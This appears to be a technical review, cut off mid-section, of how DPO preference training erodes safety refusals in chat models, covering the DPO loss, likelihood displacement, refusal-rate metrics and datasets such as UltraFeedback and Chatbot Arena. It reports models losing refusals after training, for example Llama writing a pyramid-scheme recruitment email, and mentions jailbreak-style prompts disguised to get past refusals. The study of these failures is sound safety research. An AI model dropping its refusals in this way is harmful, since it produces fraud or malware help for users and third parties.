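# How safety refusals hold up under preference optimisation on different human-preference datasets

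## Refusals, preference training and how a loss of refusals is counted

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a chat model is a language model trained to answer users. Developers want most chat models to decline certain requests, such as those for working malware or help with fraud. A refusal is a response that declines to do what the user asked. Models do not refuse such requests by default. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) note in *XSTest* that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 answered unsafe prompts helpfully, so OpenAI had to train later versions to refuse them.

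After teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, developers usually train it further using preference optimisation. This trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, ranked by people or another model, so that it writes more answers like the higher-ranked ones. The pairs mostly concern ordinary matters such as correctness, clarity and following instructions, yet the model can end up refusing fewer harmful requests than it did before.

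### From raw text to a chat model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released the data for every stage, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" text chosen for code, mathematics and general knowledge, then another 50 or 100 billion tokens that prepare the model for long documents. The final pretraining window is the last stretch of text before the next stage. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, all of this took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine.

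A pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes that. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the example answer and $y_t$ its token at position $t$. The term $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model assigns higher probability to the example answers.

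Models usually learn to refuse at this stage, through the same imitation. Developers mix harmful prompts with ordinary ones and pair each harmful prompt with a safe refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), summarising earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that when these pairs make up around 5% of the examples, the model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning pretrained models into assistants, reports how safety scores change when parts of the SFT mix are left out. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the full mix averaged 93.1 on a set of safety tests. Without the safety data, the average fell to 74.7, while the score on a test of general knowledge barely changed (62.1 against 62.0). Since the model still scored 74.7, some of its safe behaviour came from elsewhere, perhaps from the many answers in the mix that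 other chat models had written. Leaving out a large set of everyday conversations instead of the safety data raised the safety score slightly, to 95.2. This is a small difference between single runs, but it is a first hint that data unrelated to safety can affect refusals.

Olmo 3 shows the same pattern. According to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the share of unsafe answers on one set of harmful requests fell from 39.0% in the pretrained model to 3.0% after SFT in the version without reasoning traces, then rose again in the preference stage. Developers sometimes include safety examples in the preference stage too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 10,957 SFT examples and 2,203 preference pairs for Olmo 3 from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with. Many recent training recipes, including Olmo 3's, end with reinforcement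 learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### The DPO loss

Preference optimisation needs a preference dataset: a collection of prompts, each with two or more answers and a judgement of which is better. In each pair, the better-ranked answer is the chosen one and the other is the rejected one. The older way to use such data was to fit a separate reward model that scores answers, and then to train the chat model by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both steps with a single loss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

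$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r)\,]\big), \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The symbols are these:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected answer; $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the preference dataset $\mathcal{D}$.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole answer $y$ after the prompt $x$.
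- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, which is normally the SFT checkpoint.
- $h_\theta(x,y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities: positive if training has made the answer more probable, negative if less.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
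- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training discourages departures from the reference model.

With a larger $\beta$, training can lower the loss by the same amount while moving the model less far from the reference model. At the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The loss on that pair drops only to 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$, the value in Lu, Tang and Cavallaro's *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), but to 0.405 with $\beta = 0.5$.

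The formula comes from the older method by a change of variables. Rafailov and colleagues assume that each answer has a hidden reward $r$, and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_c$ to $y_r$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, which is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The older method maximises reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of distance from the reference model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The best possible model under that goal has a known form, $\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving it for the reward gives

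$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and what remains is the expression inside the DPO loss. No separate reward model is necessary.

This loss has no term for harm. A refusal enters it only as a response that someone ranked first or second in a pair, and many pairs contain no refusal.

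### Who ranks the answers

Rafailov and colleagues say that human labellers do the ranking. In practice an AI model often does it, and the two kinds of data are easy to confuse because both are called preferences.

UltraFeedback is the main example of a dataset that researchers often treat as a record of human preferences, even though its labels come from GPT-4. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not on harmlessness. The scores yield about 340,000 ranked pairs. GPT-4's scores carry some information about human preferences. A reward model that the developers trained on UltraFeedback alone picked the answer people preferred in 66.8% of cases, averaged over four human-labelled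 datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

Chatbot Arena, by contrast, records votes by users. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or marks them as tied or both bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted around 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users by January 2024. They class UltraFeedback as a synthetic approximation of human preferences. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) also distinguishes UltraFeedback's AI annotations from the human labels on Arena data.

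Human labels also vary. To build *BeaverTails*, a dataset about harmful questions, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed recipe for an illegal drug can therefore rank high for helpfulness and last for harmlessness. The workers agreed on 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons.

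Some preference pairs are labelled without a judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 such pairs in Olmo 3's preference data. The developers took the chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on the rule of thumb that the larger model writes the better answer. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs.

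### The test sets

To measure refusals, researchers put a fixed set of prompts to a model and count how many it declines. Harmful prompts alone are not enough, since a model that declined everything would get a perfect score. Some sets therefore test for over-refusal, which means refusing a request that is harmless. Four sets recur in this field:

- AdvBench has 520 short harmful instructions on subjects such as malware, fraud and weapons. Its creators made it for research on attacks against chat models, and *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) notes how many later studies reuse it to test refusal.
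- BeaverTails serves as a test set as well as a preference dataset; its questions, which people wrote to provoke harmful answers, cover 14 categories of harm.
- XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in wording, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. Studies of harmful requests use the unsafe part.
- OR-Bench, which Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, generated largely by machine, has 80,000 safe prompts likely to draw a refusal, a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts.

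### Counting what a model loses

The refusal rate of a model $\theta$ on a test set $B$ is the share of its prompts that the model refuses:

$$R_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\mathbf{1}\{\theta \text{ refuses } x\}.$$

The term in braces is 1 for a refusal and 0 for any other response. This is a simplification, because some responses decline at first and then answer anyway. Röttger and colleagues found such partial refusals and put them in a separate category. Lu and colleagues count a response as a refusal if any of ten stock phrases, such as an apology, appears in its first 300 characters. The reliability of this rule needs to be checked separately.

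Refusal erosion is the refusal rate after SFT minus the refusal rate after the next training stage, in percentage points. For a model $m$ whose next stage is DPO,

$$E_B(m) = R_B(\theta_m^{\text{SFT}}) - R_B(\theta_m^{\text{DPO}}).$$

A positive value means that the model refuses less than it did, and a negative one that it refuses more. Protection compares two models that go through the same stage. It is the erosion in a comparison model $k$ minus the erosion in the model of interest:

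$$P_B(m) = E_B(k) - E_B(m).$$

Lu and colleagues introduced these measures for an experiment on pairs of models with about a billion parameters each. The two models in a pair differed only in the final pretraining window, which held ordinary web text for one and text about safety for the other. Both then received the same SFT and the same DPO on UltraFeedback. The table gives the results for OLMo 2 and Pythia models, averaged over AdvBench, BeaverTails and the unsafe part of XSTest.

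| Model family | Final pretraining window | Refusal rate after SFT (%) | Erosion (points) | Refusal rate after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Web text | 89.5 | 32.2 | 57.3 |
| OLMo 2 | Safety text | 88.2 | 24.0 | 64.2 |
| Pythia | Web text | 84.3 | 25.3 | 59.0 |
| Pythia | Safety text | 79.6 | 10.5 | 69.1 |

In the OLMo 2 pair, protection is 32.2 minus 24.0, or 8.2 points. The last column alone shows a gap of only 6.9 points, which understates the protection because the safety-text model started 1.3 points behind. In general, the final gap equals the starting gap plus the protection. In the Pythia pair, the web-text model had a larger head start of 4.7 points, so the final gap of 10.1 points understates the protection of 14.8 points by almost a third.

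Final refusal rates can also mislead in the opposite direction. If a third OLMo 2 model refused 96.4% of harmful prompts after SFT and then lost 32.2 points, as the web-text model did, it would finish at 64.2%, level with the safety-text model. The two would look equally robust by their final rates, but the third model would have lost 8.2 points more and would probably refuse fewer harmful prompts after another round of similar training.

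Erosion is limited by the starting refusal rate. A model that starts at 20% can lose at most 20 points and might look sturdy for that reason alone. The comparison is fairest when the starting rates are close, as in the OLMo 2 pair. There the web-text model lost more than the safety-text model, both in points and as a share of its initial refusals (36% against 27%). Positive protection means only that a model lost fewer points than its twin, and the safety-text model still lost 24.

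These figures leave three questions open. The first is whether the number of refusals a given SFT checkpoint loses depends on the preference dataset. The second is whether pretraining text still affects that loss when SFT has brought two models to nearly the same refusal rate. The third is what evidence would show that an answer generalises to other datasets, including those based on human votes, since all the erosion in the table comes from a single preference dataset judged by GPT-4.

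## Why the DPO loss can lower refusals: the theory

DPO's effect on refusals depends on which answers the pairs contain and how the model generalises from them. The gradient of the loss helps explain both. It is the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the loss fastest, and each training step moves the parameters roughly the opposite way.

Write $\Delta = h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r)$ for the margin, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, and its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The reference model never changes, so it drops out of the gradient of $\Delta$. By the chain rule,

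$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\omega\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad \omega = \sigma(-\beta\Delta).$$

The first term in the inner brackets raises the likelihood of the chosen answer, and the second lowers that of the rejected answer. The weight $\omega$ starts at one half and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already separates well have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model could degenerate when trained without this weight.

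This update can make a refusal less probable in three ways. First, the refusal may be the rejected answer in a pair. Second, a pair with no refusal may teach the model a habit, such as answering at once and at length, that carries over to harmful prompts. Third, the update may lower the probability of the chosen answer, even when that answer is a refusal, and raise the probability of some other answer, which is called likelihood displacement.

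### When the refusal is the rejected answer

When one answer to a prompt refuses, the other complies, and the judge prefers the one that complies, DPO directly trains the model to make the refusal less likely. Developers often want this for harmless prompts, since it corrects over-refusal. But refusals of harmless and harmful requests tend to open with the same few words, so making those words less likely after a harmless prompt can also make them less likely after a harmful one.

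A judge may also rank a refusal of a harmful request below a harmful answer. This can happen in UltraFeedback because GPT-4 did not score the dataset's answers for harmlessness. How often it happens in a given dataset has to be measured.

The same gradient makes refusals more likely when they are the chosen answers. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three pretrained models on safety data, using either SFT or ORPO, a relative of DPO that adds a preference term to the SFT loss. They tested the models on harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, many of them disguised to get past refusals. For Llama-3.1-8B, 34.3% of these attacks succeeded after SFT and 1.2% after ORPO; for Gemma-2-9B, 31.0% and 0.0% did. The two methods used different sets of prompts, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the loss function, but the results show that preference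 training can make a model safer when the pairs reward safe answers.

### When a lesson carries over from pairs without refusals

A model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one prompt changes its answers to others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, approximate the change that one update on a prompt $x$ makes to the next-token log-probabilities after another prompt $x'$:

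$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x') \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw token scores on the training example. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similarly the model treats the two prompts, and $\mathcal{A}$ keeps the probabilities summing to one. If $\mathcal{K}$ is near zero, training on $x$ has almost no effect on the model's predictions for $x'$. In Ren and Sutherland's example with handwritten digits, training a network to label an image as a 4 also makes it more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4.

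For answers of a single token, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, derived a more specific formula. A pair on prompt $x$ changes the log-probability of a token $z$ after a different prompt $x'$ in proportion to

$$\big(\mathbf{1}\{z=y_c\}-\mathbf{1}\{z=y_r\}+\pi(y_r\mid x')-\pi(y_c\mid x')\big)\,\langle \mathbf{s}_{x'},\mathbf{s}_{x}\rangle.$$

The vector $\mathbf{s}_x$ is the hidden state, which the model computes from the text so far and uses to score the next token. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two vectors point broadly the same way.

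Suppose the chosen response in a pair about cooking opens with "Sure" and the rejected one with "Well". Suppose also that, after some harmful prompt, the model begins with "I" (as in "I can't help") with probability 0.90, "Sure" with 0.05 and "Well" with 0.01. The term in round brackets is then 0.96 for "Sure" and −0.04 for "I". If the inner product is positive, training on the cooking pair makes "Sure" more likely after the harmful prompt and "I" slightly less likely. "I" would instead become more likely if the model were more likely to begin with "Well" than with "Sure" after the harmful prompt. Razin and colleagues found positive inner products between all the prompts they compared in one dataset.

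One pair has a tiny effect, but a preference dataset may hold tens of thousands of pairs that favour the same style. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that, during DPO, updates from one pair changed the probabilities of related answers in other pairs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies Ren and Sutherland's formula to over-refusal and follows only the first token, because whole answers are much harder to analyse. The formulas give the direction of the effect on refusals but not its size, which researchers would have to measure by training a model on a dataset without refusals and counting how many refusals it loses.

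### Likelihood displacement in a three-word model

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer loses proportionally more. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so the lost probability must go to answers outside the pair, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report this.

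Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example opposite in meaning. Catastrophic displacement can arise even in a model with a vocabulary of three words. The model scores each word by the inner product of the hidden state and that word's output vector. It then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. The output vectors are No (2, 0.5), Never (2, −0.5) and Yes (0, 3), and the hidden state starts at (2, 0), which gives scores of 4, 4 and 0.

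When DPO trains the model to prefer No to Never with the output vectors held fixed, it moves the hidden state along the difference between those two words' vectors. The difference is (0, 1) because the large first coordinate they share cancels out. Yes has by far the largest second coordinate, so its score rises fastest.

| Hidden state | Probability of No | Probability of Never | Probability of Yes |
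|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| (2, 1) | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| (2, 2) | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.71 |

By the last row, No is more than seven times as probable as Never, so the loss has gone down as intended. But the model now answers Yes 71% of the time. The outcome also depends on the amount of training, since a run that stopped at (2, 1) would have raised the probability of No.

This result depends on the hidden state moving. Suppose that it stays at (2, 0) and training changes the output vectors instead. The score for No rises, the score for Never falls and the score for Yes stays at 0. When the scores reach 5, 3 and 0, the gap between No and Never and the DPO loss are both the same as in the last row of the table. But No now has a probability of 0.88, and Yes has a probability of only 0.006. Razin and colleagues proved that, for a single prompt with one-token answers, the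 chosen answer's probability cannot fall if the hidden state is fixed. Real training changes both the hidden states and the output vectors, and the result depends on which effect is stronger.

Their general result for one-token answers says that the chosen token is under more downward pressure the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle \mathbf{u}_c,\mathbf{u}_r\rangle + \sum_{z\neq y_c,\,y_r}\pi(z\mid x)\,\langle \mathbf{u}_z,\mathbf{u}_c-\mathbf{u}_r\rangle,$$

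where $\mathbf{u}_z$ is the output vector of token $z$, and $\mathbf{u}_c$ and $\mathbf{u}_r$ are those of the chosen and rejected tokens. The first term is large when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar output vectors. The sum is large when other probable tokens lie in the direction of the update, as Yes does in the example. The proof treats hidden states as freely adjustable and training steps as very small, which is a simplification.

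In real language models, too, preference training can make the preferred answer less likely and raise the probability of words with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues trained models for 100 steps on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" cut the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that gained included "No" and "Never". Each figure is the largest drop between any two training steps. The shift to the opposite meaning did not always last. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained about 0.40 after five steps, but by step 25 most of the gain had gone to other spellings of "No", such as the lower-case word with a space before it.

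### A score for similar answers

With longer answers, displacement also depends on the hidden states that the model computes along the way. Let $\mathbf{S}_c$ be the sum of these hidden states over the chosen answer and $\mathbf{S}_r$ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of a pair as

$$\text{CHES} = \langle \mathbf{S}_c,\mathbf{S}_r\rangle - \lVert\mathbf{S}_c\rVert^2.$$

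A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly, and predicts more displacement. The score is approximate because it sets a group of coefficients in the exact formula to 1, although only a little over two thirds of them were positive in the models and datasets that the researchers checked.

The CHES score still predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues trained models on 512-pair groups from UltraFeedback with different CHES scores. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. An older measure of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer, so the researchers corrected the score for length before using it to filter data.

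### The refusal experiments on Gemma and Llama

To test whether displacement affects refusals, Razin and colleagues used two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and set aside 15% for testing. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt. Refusals ranked above answers that complied, and a reward model ranked the pair when both answers refused or both complied. The researchers then ran DPO for one pass over the training pairs, which took only about 12 steps at 32 pairs per step. They used $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$.

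Both models refused less after DPO, even though no refusal was ranked below a compliant answer in any pair. Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on the test prompts were similar. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, like No and Never in the example above. In one such pair, Llama declined twice to write an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after DPO.

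Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. The first added an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the chosen answer. The second replaced the pairs with refusals and compliant answers that other models had written and people had labelled. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores.

| Training | Effect on refusals | Change in log-probability of chosen answers, Gemma | Same, Llama |
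|---|---|---|---|
| All original pairs | Large fall | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| Original pairs with SFT term | No fall | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| Human-labelled pairs | No fall | +54.6 | +24.9 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% of original pairs | Rise | −45.7 | −27.7 |

The models in the last row complicate the explanation because they refused more even though the chosen answers lost a great deal of probability. This can happen because a refusal can be worded in many ways, and one wording can lose probability to another. The log-probability of the chosen answer is therefore a poor substitute for counting refusals. Filtering also left only about 18 pairs, so these models received less training. That might explain why their refusals did not fall, but not why they rose. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would make a good comparison.

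The experiment shows that displacement can remove refusals when the training prompts are harmful. It is weaker evidence about a general dataset such as UltraFeedback, where Razin and colleagues measured the probability of chosen answers but did not measure refusals. They also think displacement is often benign in general instruction training. Displacement on ordinary prompts would weaken refusals only if its effects carried over to harmful prompts.

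### What later work confirmed and disputed

Later studies also find that chosen answers often lose probability. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found that both the chosen and rejected answers lost probability when DPO trained models to prefer correct or efficient code. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still links displacement to pairs of answers that the model treats as similar, but proposes using these pairs differently instead of discarding them.

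Researchers agree less about the cause. Ren and Sutherland attribute the fall to a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an already improbable answer shifts most of the freed probability to whichever answer was most probable before. Razin and colleagues object that this cannot be the whole explanation. In the simple setting that Ren and Sutherland analysed, where the hidden state is fixed, the upward push on the chosen answer always offsets the squeezing. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as the same phenomenon and traces it to the push against rejected answers, whose effects grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply.

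After safety training, the most probable answer to a harmful prompt is usually a refusal, so squeezing on its own should often make refusals stronger. In Razin and colleagues' theory, probability can move to a compliant answer instead, which fits the Gemma and Llama results better.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that the push against rejected answers may also help DPO to generalise better than SFT. If so, weakening that push to protect refusals could make the model generalise less well.

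### How training settings should change the loss of refusals

The strength of the push from one pair is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. At the start of training, this is 0.05 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.25 for $\beta = 0.5$. Once the margin $\Delta$ passes about 5, the smaller $\beta$ gives the stronger push, and at a margin of 20 the values are about 0.012 and 0.00002. With a larger $\beta$, the push therefore starts stronger but fades much sooner, which keeps the model closer to the reference model and should preserve more refusals. Common optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp rescale the gradients, which largely cancels the stronger initial push but not the earlier fading.

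A higher learning rate or more steps should generally reduce refusals more, because the model moves further from its SFT checkpoint. But refusals need not fall steadily, as the three-word model shows. Ren and Sutherland found that running DPO for too long makes even the desired answers less likely, and that the effect is worse after a longer SFT stage. Two studies of the same preference dataset could therefore find different drops in refusals because they used different learning rates or numbers of steps. Distance from the checkpoint does not fully explain the drop, since Lu and colleagues found that their safety-text and web-text models moved about equally far during DPO.

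It also matters who wrote the answers. Pairs are on-policy if the model being trained wrote both answers, and off-policy if people or other models wrote them. Rafailov and colleagues' basic recipe samples both answers from the SFT model, but they also expected developers to reuse public datasets. If the model that wrote a dataset's answers is unavailable, they suggest first training the starting model to imitate the chosen answers, to reduce the mismatch.

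In Ren and Sutherland's theory, pushing down an answer causes less squeezing when the model is fairly likely to produce it. This favours on-policy pairs, because their rejected answers come from the model itself. For off-policy data, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) proposes extending the training before DPO to make the rejected answers less improbable. With this change, other answers lost probability more slowly during DPO.

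The developers of Index-1.9B, a small model from the video platform Bilibili, also had more success with answers from their own model. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first used human-written refusals as the chosen answers. The SFT model assigned this text a low probability, and training on it inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills. When they used refusals generated by the SFT model instead, it learned to decline unsafe requests without these side effects.

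However, on-policy pairs are not always safer. Razin and colleagues' models refused less often after training on pairs they wrote themselves, but kept refusing after training on human-labelled pairs from other models. A model that usually refuses will often write two similar refusals to the same harmful prompt, and such pairs tend to have high CHES scores. Li and colleagues paired each refusal with the SFT model's ordinary response, so the two answers may have been less similar.

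### What should happen when the dataset changes

Each explanation predicts that different features of a dataset will matter, and that different edits will reduce erosion.

| Explanation | Erosion should be larger with | An edit that should reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals are the rejected answers | More pairs that rank a refusal below a compliant answer, especially on harmful prompts | Remove these pairs or reverse their ranking |
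| Lessons carry over | More chosen answers that comply at once, on prompts that the model treats like harmful ones | Randomly reorder the answers in pairs without refusals, so that they teach no consistent lesson |
| Likelihood displacement | More pairs with similar answers, especially on harmful prompts | Remove the pairs with the highest CHES scores |

Random reordering is a useful test because it should affect carry-over and displacement differently. Carry-over needs many pairs to favour the same kind of answer, but displacement apparently does not, since Razin and colleagues got similar results when they ranked answers of the same type at random. If training on a dataset with no refusals still erodes refusals after random reordering, displacement is the more likely explanation.

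Measuring over-refusal can also help test these explanations. If models lose refusals because the pairs penalise them, or because the models learn to answer at once, they should refuse fewer harmless requests too. If displacement is the cause, refusals of harmless requests need not fall.

None of these explanations depends directly on whether a person or an AI model ranked the answers, because the DPO loss treats both kinds of label the same way. Replacing GPT-4's scores with human votes should change how much refusals erode only if it changes which answers win, or if the new dataset also has different prompts and answers. Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback differ in all of these respects, so finding more erosion with one than the other would not by itself identify the cause. Changing one feature of a single dataset while holding the training dose constant would be more informative.

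## What preference datasets reward when one answer refuses

Researchers can check whether people in a preference dataset preferred refusals to the answers they were paired with, without training a chat model. The results differ sharply between datasets. Visitors to Chatbot Arena usually vote against an answer that refuses. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers tended to reject answers that complied with violent or illegal requests.

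General comparisons of preference datasets tend not to measure whether the datasets favour refusals. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* examined scale, label noise and information content. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) graded the pairs in five DPO datasets, including UltraFeedback and the Tulu 3 data, for prompt quality, difficulty and reward. A dataset could score well on all of these measures and still train a model to refuse less.

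### Prompts, answers and labels

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, split the making of a preference pair into three steps:

$$\Pr(x, y_A, y_B, w) = \Pr(x)\;\Pr(y_A, y_B \mid x)\;\Pr(w \mid x, y_A, y_B).$$

Someone supplies a prompt $x$, models usually write the two answers $y_A$ and $y_B$, and a judge picks the winner $w$. The judge can only express preferences about ways the two answers differ. Movva and colleagues call any consistent difference between paired answers a measurable preference, because a judge could in principle vote on it. They call it an expressed preference if it predicts the votes.

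A preference label directly favours or penalises refusing only when one model refuses and the other complies. If both models refuse to write a phishing email, for example, the vote can reward the more polite refusal but not refusing itself, and if both write it, the vote can only reward the better email. The other two ways of losing refusals, carry-over from ordinary pairs and likelihood displacement, can happen without such a pair, so an audit of refusals cannot rule them out.

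PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the source of the answers matters. Annotators for both datasets received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and often differ in whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values. Those answers differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options, and none of the 31 features that Movva and colleagues could describe in that dataset is about refusing. Annotators with strong views on refusals therefore had almost no chance to express them.

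### How the features were found

Movva and colleagues did not set out to look for refusals. Their method finds the ways in which paired answers differ and then tests which of them predict the votes:

1. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers subtract one answer's embedding from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, compresses that difference into 32 numbers and learns to reconstruct the original from them. Only about four of the 32 are non-zero for a typical pair, which pushes each number to stand for one recognisable feature. The sign shows which answer has more of it.
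3. GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what separates the answers. A smaller version of GPT-5 then applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these labels correlate significantly with the feature's values.
4. A regression estimates how each feature relates to the votes.

The regression for feature $j$ is

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(a + b_j z_j + c\,\ell),$$

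where $z_j$ is the feature's value, $\ell$ is the difference in word count between the two answers, and $a$, $b_j$ and $c$ are fitted numbers. The length term matters because judges often prefer longer answers and refusals are usually short. Without it, a vote for length could look like a vote against refusing. Movva and colleagues convert $b_j$ into a change in win rate. A figure of −31 points means that an answer's predicted chance of winning is 31 points lower when it has more of the feature than when its rival does, at equal length.

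The researchers applied the method to seven datasets: Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF (a safety dataset from the group behind BeaverTails), the preference data for Tulu 3, and Reddit comments ranked by upvotes. They removed non-English conversations and tried to remove questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding questions, because votes on those would depend mostly on correctness.

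The features explain some datasets much better than others. Movva and colleagues measured this with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a model that always scores the preferred answer higher. On Arena, the features reached 0.700, close to the 0.716 of a reward model given the full text. On HH-RLHF, they reached only 0.587, compared with the reward model's 0.789. The features therefore capture most of what is predictable about Arena votes but miss much of what decides an HH-RLHF label. The gap on HH-RLHF may be partly because the method uses the answers but not the prompt, and whether a refusal is a good answer depends on the request.

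### Opposite results in Arena and HH-RLHF

The strongest feature in the Arena data was refusing the user's request, which was active in 16% of pairs and lowered the win rate by 31 points. Cautious, noncommittal answers lowered it by 21 points, and avoiding sexual descriptions or role-play lowered it by 14. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature and found that one model had correctly refused a toxic request while the other had often produced unsafe text, which voters overwhelmingly chose.

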